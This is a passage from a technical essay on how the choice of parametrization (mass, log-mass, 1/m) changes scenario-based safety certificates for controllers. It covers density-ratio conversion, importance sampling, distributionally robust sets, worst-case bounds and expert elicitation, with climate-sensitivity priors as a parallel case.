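| Standard error of λ | Upper bound, prior uniform in λ | Upper bound, prior uniform in S |
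|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.9 °C | 8.5 °C |
| 0.2 | 4.1 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 0.1 | 3.5 °C | 3.5 °C |

When the error is large, the likelihood is spread over values of λ that the two priors weight very differently. Once the error is small, only a narrow interval of λ remains plausible. Both priors are nearly flat within that interval, so people who chose different priors reach nearly the same conclusions about λ.

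With more evidence, the choice of prior has come to matter less, though it still matters. In 2020, an international assessment combined evidence on individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past. Its main calculation used uniform priors on the feedbacks and gave a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C for climate sensitivity. A prior uniform in sensitivity raised the upper bound by about a fifth, to 5.7 °C. With Forster and Gregory's data, the choice of prior had changed the upper bound by a factor of four. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, used expert judgment to weigh the lines of evidence instead of relying on a single prior. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

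Data cannot correct every prior. A prior that stops at 10 °C gives zero probability to a climate sensitivity of 11 °C, so the posterior probability is also zero, whatever the data. Data also help little where they barely depend on the parameter. For example, 20th-century warming barely changes with sensitivity when sensitivity is very high.

A scenario certificate has no such mechanism, because the simulator's draws are not observations of the real parameter. More draws make the disagreement between parametrizations clearer, whereas more measurements of the climate made it smaller. Suppose one engineer tests the arm that flings away objects below 1 kg with uniform draws over mass, and another tests it with uniform draws over log-mass. After 20 draws each, they might well see similar numbers of failures. After a million draws each, the first will report a violation probability very close to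 6.7% and the second very close to 25%.

The same is true of an ensemble that nobody compares with observations. Running another million versions of the climate model would show the distributions for uniform fall rates and uniform residence times in finer detail, but would not bring them closer together. To narrow the gap between the two engineers' results, someone has to weigh objects that the arm will lift. The engineers can then update their distributions for mass, as climate scientists update a prior, but each must rerun the test with draws from the new distribution.

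## How can a guarantee be made less dependent on the parametrization?

Engineers who learn more about the masses don't always have to rerun the test. If the first test report states that the arm fails below 1 kg, they can compute V for any distribution of masses, because the failure set doesn't depend on the distribution. They can't do this from a report that gives only "V = 6.7%". The easiest improvement is therefore to publish the range, the sampling density and the failures in physical units, for example "mass drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 8 kg, all failures below 1 kg".

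When a single parameter matters, locating the failures takes few extra simulations. With 299 uniform draws, neighboring draws are about 25 grams apart on average. If one fails and the next passes, the tester can simulate the midpoint and keep halving the interval, which locates the edge of the failure set to within about 1 gram after five runs. With many parameters, the failure set may be too complicated to describe, but the tester can still publish every draw and its outcome. If no draw failed, the lowest safety scores indicate which of the sampled parameter values came closest to failing.

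Disclosure prevents misunderstandings, but readers still have to choose a distribution themselves. A reader who has no idea how often the arm will encounter objects lighter than 1 kg can't say how often it will fail.

### Converting a bound

A tester who doesn't know the failure set can still use the density ratio to convert a certificate from the sampling distribution P to another distribution Q. If C is the largest ratio of Q's density to P's, certifying a failure probability of at most ε/C under P guarantees one of at most ε under Q. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) call ε/C a perturbed risk level and prove that it can replace ε in the scenario approach, for finished controllers as well as for designs.

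C is the smallest number such that no event is more than C times as probable under Q as under P. Expressing both distributions in log-mass instead of mass doesn't change the probability of any event, so C stays the same. The change multiplies the densities p and q by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels in q/p.

For the arm example's mass range of 0.5 to 8 kg, 299 failure-free draws uniform over mass certify with 95% confidence that the failure probability under that distribution is at most 1%. Certifying the same bound for a log-uniform distribution takes 1,620 failure-free draws, still sampled uniformly over mass, because C, the largest ratio of the target density to the sampling density, is 5.41. For a distribution uniform over 1/m, C is 16 and certification takes 4,792 draws.

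Heinlein and colleagues tested the conversion on a simulated controller that plans two steps ahead under random disturbances. They designed it with 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square, then ran it with disturbances drawn only from the square's four corner regions, at four times the uniform density. Their formulas bound the average violation probability at 0.2% under the uniform distribution and 0.8% under the corner distribution. In 800 repetitions, the violation rates they measured were slightly below these bounds.

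The conversion doesn't depend on labels, but the tester still has to specify Q, or at least a limit on C. P must also cover every value that can occur under Q.

### Reweighting existing draws

If some draws failed, the tester can estimate V under Q without running new simulations. The method is importance sampling, which He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, describe as a way to study rare events. Each failing draw counts q/p times instead of once, so the estimate is

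V̂ = (1/N) Σ q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ), summed over the draws that failed.

For example, suppose the program drew masses uniformly and the tester wants V for a log-uniform distribution. A failure at 0.5 kg then counts 5.41 times and a failure at 1 kg counts 2.71 times. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is

(1/N)(∫ q²/p dx − Q(F)²), with the integral taken over the failure set.

The reweighted estimate has a large variance when Q gives much more density to the failures than P does. For the arm that fails below 1 kg, reweighting 1,000 uniform draws estimates the log-uniform V of 25% with a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 log-uniform draws. The reweighted draws therefore give the same precision as about 205 log-uniform draws. When Q is uniform over 1/m, they give the same precision as about 53 draws from Q.

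Reweighting can also make a test more efficient. If a controller fails only between 0.5 and 0.575 kg, its V in mass is 1%. Draws uniform over mass land in that interval 1% of the time, while draws uniform over 1/m land there 13.9% of the time. After reweighting, the draws over 1/m estimate V in mass with about one sixteenth of the variance that uniform draws over mass would give. A tester who suspects trouble with light objects can sample them more often and still report V in mass.

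But reweighting is uninformative when a test finds no failures, because the estimate and its estimated variance are then zero for every Q. The tester has to use C instead.

Both methods fail when q/p has no upper limit, as in the change from mass to edge length for the wooden cubes. C is then infinite, and the variance of the reweighted estimate can be infinite too.

A *defensive mixture* solves this problem by including some draws from Q itself. Suppose the program draws one cube in ten uniformly by edge length and the others uniformly by mass. The edge-length distribution then never has more than ten times the density of the mixture, so a bound of 0.1% for the mixture gives 1% for edge length. More generally, if a share α of the draws comes from Q, the density ratio is at most 1/α. He and Owen credit Hesterberg with a bound on the variance as well, which is at most

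(1/α)(σ² + (1 − α)V²)/N,

where σ² is the variance of a single direct draw from Q.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) extends the idea to a sampling distribution that a program learns from data. The program mixes in a share δ of a fixed distribution. One part of the error bound grows as δ shrinks, because rare draws then get large weights. Another part grows with δ, because fewer draws come from the learned distribution.

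### Testing several parametrizations at once

An engineer who can't choose between mass, log-mass and 1/m can ask for a guarantee that holds under all three. For each draw, the program samples from one of k distributions, chosen with equal probability. The failure probability under this mixture is the average of the failure probabilities under the k distributions. If any of those exceeds ε, the average exceeds ε/k. Certifying that the failure probability under the mixture is at most ε/k therefore guarantees that it is at most ε under each distribution.

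For k = 3, ε = 1% and β = 5%, this takes 898 failure-free draws. The tester could instead run three separate tests, dividing β equally among them, which takes 408 draws each, or 1,224 in total. The tester could then publish whichever certificates succeed, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is false.

The mixture's advantage disappears if the tester publishes results only when all three tests pass. For results to be published on a controller that violates at least one of the bounds, the controller would have to pass the test for that bound, and with 299 draws the chance of that is at most 5%. The three tests take 897 draws in total, one fewer than the mixture needs.

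The mixture needs fewer than 898 failure-free draws because the three distributions overlap. The factor of three would be necessary only if a failure set could be likely under one distribution and have almost no probability under the others. For the arm's range, the largest density ratio between any of the three distributions and their mixture is only 2.14. The following table shows how many failure-free draws, calculated from the actual ratios, guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% under all three distributions with 95% confidence.

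| What the program draws from | Largest density ratio | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over mass | 16 | 4,792 |
| Uniform over log-mass | 2.96 | 885 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 2.14 | 641 |
| Equal mixture of mass and 1/m | 1.88 | 563 |

The last mixture contains no log-uniform draws but still covers the log-uniform distribution, which lies between the two distributions being mixed. It also covers a uniform distribution over the square root of mass. Mixing two extremes can therefore cover what lies between them, which partly answers the objection that a list of parametrizations has no natural end. However, a uniform distribution over the cube of mass gives more weight to heavy objects than either distribution in the mixture, and including it would raise the density ratio to 5.3.

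The mixture has a further advantage when there are many parameters. If the program draws either all 20 parameters, all their logarithms, or all their reciprocals uniformly, the factor is still at most three, whereas the constants for converting directly from one distribution to another multiply with each parameter. But if the tester wants to allow a different choice for each parameter, there are 3²⁰ combinations (about 3.5 billion), and dividing ε by that number is useless.

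Related methods are already in use. He and Owen report that Veach recommended drawing equally from each distribution in computer graphics, where different distributions are good at finding different paths of light. He and Owen recommend fixing the number of draws from each in advance, which can reduce the variance and never increases it. Equal shares waste draws when only a few of many distributions are useful, so they calculate better shares from a preliminary sample.

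Heinlein and colleagues instead looked for one normal distribution that could stand in for 25 others, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. The densities of the 25 are at most 2.05 times the density of the best one, so certifying a failure probability of at most 0.49% under it guarantees at most 1% under all 25. An equal mixture of the 25 would guarantee a ratio of at most 25 without further calculation.

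### Imprecise probability

A list of parametrizations can also describe ignorance. Imprecise probability, a theory developed by the statistician Peter Walley among others, represents what someone knows as a set of distributions. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that distributions in the set assign to it. For the arm that fails below 1 kg, the set of three distributions uniform over mass, log-mass and 1/m gives failure a lower probability of 6.7% and an upper probability of 53.3%.

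Using a set of distributions avoids the contradiction in the principle of indifference. But if the set contained every distribution, the lower probability of failure would be 0 and the upper probability 1 for any failure set that is neither empty nor the whole range. To learn anything, the engineer has to exclude some distributions, and needs a reason for excluding them.

Tomassini, Reichert and colleagues (2007) used such a set of priors for climate sensitivity in *Robust Bayesian Uncertainty Analysis of Climate System Properties*. They chose an upper and a lower curve and allowed every distribution whose density could be rescaled to fit between them. The upper curve was flat from 1 to 10 °C, and the lower one had the shape of a typical expert's estimate, with a mean of 3 °C. They chose the curves so that the set included the uniform prior and several priors that experts had given.

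They then updated the whole set with observations of surface temperature and ocean heat. The probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C was 16% with the uniform prior but ranged from 1% to 24% across the set. Tomassini and colleagues treat this range as a measure of how much the prior matters and attach little importance to the exact limits.

Once the two curves are fixed, changing from sensitivity to feedback doesn't affect the result, because the change multiplies both curves by the same factor. But the choice of curves can still depend on the parametrization. A flat upper curve over sensitivity is not flat over feedback, so a team that began with feedback could easily have chosen a different set.

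### Distributions near a chosen center

Control engineers often define a set by choosing a central distribution P and including everything within some distance of it. They then look for a controller that works under every distribution in the set, which is called distributionally robust optimization. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = ∫ q ln(q/p) dx.

Any one-to-one change of parameter leaves this divergence the same, because it changes neither the ratio q/p nor the probability q dx of each small interval. But the engineer still has to choose the center of the set. For the arm, a set of radius 0.28 centered on the log-uniform distribution also includes the distribution uniform over mass and the one uniform over 1/m, but a set of the same radius centered on the distribution uniform over mass includes neither of the other two.

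The guarantee therefore depends on the center. With a radius of 0.1, the upper probability that the arm fails is 20% if the center is uniform over mass, 46% if it is uniform over log-mass and 75% if it is uniform over 1/m.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also poorly suited to strict guarantees, because a rare event can become much more likely while the divergence stays small. To cover their 25 normal distributions, Heinlein and colleagues needed a radius of 0.19. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1% throughout a set of that size, the probability at the center must be about 2 in 100 billion, which they report as zero. Total variation, another common measure, is even less suitable. It limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions, and they needed a radius of 0.24, so an event that never happens at the center could have a probability of 24%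 elsewhere in the set. With the density ratio, they only had to lower the violation probability at the center from 1% to 0.49%.

### When distance depends on units of mass

Much recent work uses the Wasserstein distance instead. It measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes the radius of a Wasserstein set as a transportation budget.

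The budget depends on how the engineer measures distance between parameter values. Measured in mass, moving 1% of the probability from 1.1 to 0.9 kg uses as much of the budget as moving it from 7.9 to 7.7 kg. Measured in log-mass, the first move uses nearly eight times as much as the second. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance therefore changes with the parametrization, unless the engineer also converts the distance between parameter values so that two masses 200 grams apart still count as 200 grams apart in log-mass.

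Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, connect this distance to scenario certificates for cases where the data come from a simulator but the device will work in the real world. They allow any measure of distance between scenarios. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the result to predicting which states a system can reach. If the prediction holds for a sampled scenario and everything within a distance R of it, except with probability ε, then under any distribution within a Wasserstein distance w of P it fails with probability at most

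ε + w/R.

The second term comes from pairing each real scenario with a simulated one so that the average distance within pairs is w, or as close to w as we like. At most a share w/R of the pairs can then be more than R apart. In all other pairs, the two scenarios are close enough for the extra margin to cover the difference.

Pantazis and Chong fitted the bound on 1,000 simulated trajectories and tested it on 3,000 from a slightly shifted distribution, where the violation rate stayed below the bound. They warn that the bound can become much weaker when the distributions differ a lot. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) uses the same theory to protect an energy storage service against differences between its training data and later conditions.

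The bound is nearly useless for a change of parametrization over a wide range. For the arm, the uniform distributions over mass and over log-mass are 1.54 kg apart. To keep w/R at 1%, the controller would have to work within 154 kg of every draw, but the whole range spans only 7.5 kg. The density ratio gives a much better bound here.

The Wasserstein distance is more useful than a density ratio when small errors move parameters outside the sampled range. Suppose real masses differ from the simulated ones by an average of 1 gram and, with probability at least 1 − ε, the controller works for every mass within 100 grams of the one drawn. The bound on the real failure probability is then ε plus 1%. The density ratio could be infinite, because some real objects might weigh slightly more than the sampled maximum of 8 kg. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety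 and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) also prefers Wasserstein sets, because they include a wider range of relevant distributions than Kullback–Leibler sets.

The center of the set is also a choice. Many methods center the set on measured data, which provide a good reason to use one distribution rather than another. But if the data are draws from a simulator, the set only surrounds the distribution that the engineer picked. Even with real data, *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) warns that sets large enough to contain the true distribution with a guaranteed probability suffer from the curse of dimensionality, so they become impractical as the number of parameters grows.

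### Bounding the worst case

The largest error over a fixed set of parameter values doesn't depend on any distribution, so a worst-case bound stays the same under any parametrization as long as the set contains the same physical systems. If the arm's positioning error is greatest at 0.7 kg, it is greatest there whether the engineer uses mass, log-mass or 1/m as the parameter. An ordinary scenario certificate doesn't provide a worst-case bound, since it allows failures of any severity on a share ε of the draws.

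The two can be connected if there is a limit on how fast the error can change, called a Lipschitz condition. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) generalizes a result by Kanamori and Takeda that uses this condition.

Suppose the arm's positioning error must stay below 5 mm, and that changing the load by 1 kg changes the error by at most 2 mm. The tester finds no error above the limit in 299 uniform draws over mass, and concludes with 95% confidence that V is at most 1%, or 75 grams of the range. If the error exceeded 5.15 mm at some mass, it would also exceed 5 mm at every mass within 75 grams of it. Those masses would cover more than 1% of the range, even if the first mass were at the edge. The tester can therefore conclude, with the same 95% confidence, that the error is at most 5.15 mm everywhere between 0.5 and 8 kg.

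This conclusion doesn't involve a distribution. A tester who needs the 5 mm limit to hold everywhere can require every draw to stay below 4.85 mm.

A poor choice of parametrization still makes the bound weaker or the test longer, but it doesn't make the bound false. If the tester draws log-mass uniformly, 1% of the probability covers 219 grams at the heavy end of the range, and the worst-case bound becomes 5.44 mm. As in the search for the largest tracking error, uniform draws over mass are better when the engineer knows how much the error changes per kilogram.

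In one example, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues design a filter that detects intrusions into the control of a power network. They draw a number α uniformly between 0 and 1 to set the balance between two patterns of disturbance, one dominated by low frequencies. If they drew α² uniformly instead, values of α below 0.01 would have a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%. The worst disturbance would be the same, but finding it would take many more draws if it were near α = 0.

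The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as in Polyak and Shcherbakov's calculation. If the worst point is in a corner, you need 59 uniform draws for one parameter, but about 9.6 million for five, to be 95% confident that at least one draw falls within 5% of each parameter's range from that point.

The method also needs a valid limit on how fast the error changes. Engineers may not have one for a learned controller, and no such limit exists if a small change in friction makes a robot suddenly slip and fall. A safety score that measures how close the robot came to falling may change more gradually than one that only records whether it fell.

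For a design, the link to the worst case covers cost but not whether the design satisfies every constraint. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues bound the difference between the cost of the sampled design and that of the best design for the full set. They also give an example in which the sampled design almost certainly violates at least one constraint in the full set, however many draws the engineer uses. The decision variable in this example must not exceed any value that an uncertain number between 0 and 1 can take, so the only safe choices are 0 and below. The scenario approach picks the smallest sampled number, which is almost surely above 0. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the scenario guarantee applies to a relaxed problem that allows a small probability of violation.

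### Using evidence instead of a default

Measurements can replace the choice of a parametrization. If the arm will work in a warehouse, an engineer can pick 59 objects at random from those it will handle, weigh them and simulate each one. If the arm passes all 59 simulations, its violation probability for the warehouse's objects is at most 5% with 95% confidence. Recording the weights as logarithms would not change this bound, because the same objects would be simulated. Lowering the bound to 1% at the same confidence would require the arm to pass simulations of 299 randomly picked objects.

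Resampling the same 59 weights 10,000 times doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because it adds no information about objects the engineer never weighed. The measurements also have to be representative. If Schnitzer and colleagues tested their drone only on summer days, the certificate would not cover winter.

Evidence can also replace the uniform default for only some of the parameters. The balancing-wheel test, for example, resampled recorded data for two of its parameters. The choice of parametrization is then arbitrary only for the parameters still drawn uniformly, but a failure that depends on those can still have a very different probability in another parametrization.

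Measurements can also set the size of a safety margin, as in the aircraft example in the 2025 paper by Campi and colleagues. They used 1,350 data points from 12 flights to fit a band that should contain a measured output of the aircraft. The band failed to contain 1.36% of 5,000 other points from the same flights and 1.92% of 5,000 points from four different flights.

They then studied how much data points vary between flights and fitted a second band that also had to contain shifted versions of the original points. This band was 18% wider, but only 0.20% of the points from the original flights and 0.34% of those from the new flights fell outside it. The engineers based the extra width on recorded differences between flights, so they didn't have to guess how far real conditions might differ from their data.

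When measurements are unavailable, engineers can ask experts. The most useful questions are about shares of real cases, such as what fraction of the warehouse's objects weigh less than 1 kg. The answer does not depend on the parametrization. If an expert says 10%, then V is 10% for the arm that fails below 1 kg, and no one has to decide whether mass or log-mass is uniform.

A few such answers can help even when they don't match the failure set exactly. Suppose the arm fails below 0.75 kg. Without the expert, V is 3.3% with a uniform distribution over mass, 14.6% over log-mass and 35.6% over 1/m. If the expert says that 10% of objects weigh between 0.5 and 1 kg, and the engineer assumes a uniform distribution only within that interval, the three results are 5.0%, 5.8% and 6.7%. V can't exceed 10% under any distribution that agrees with the expert.

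Experts can be wrong, and several may make the same mistake, so engineers can ask them for a range instead of a single share and carry it through the calculation as lower and upper probabilities. If the experts put the share of objects below 1 kg between 5% and 20%, the arm that fails on all of these objects has a violation probability between 5% and 20%. Weighing a hundred objects would then test the experts' judgment directly.
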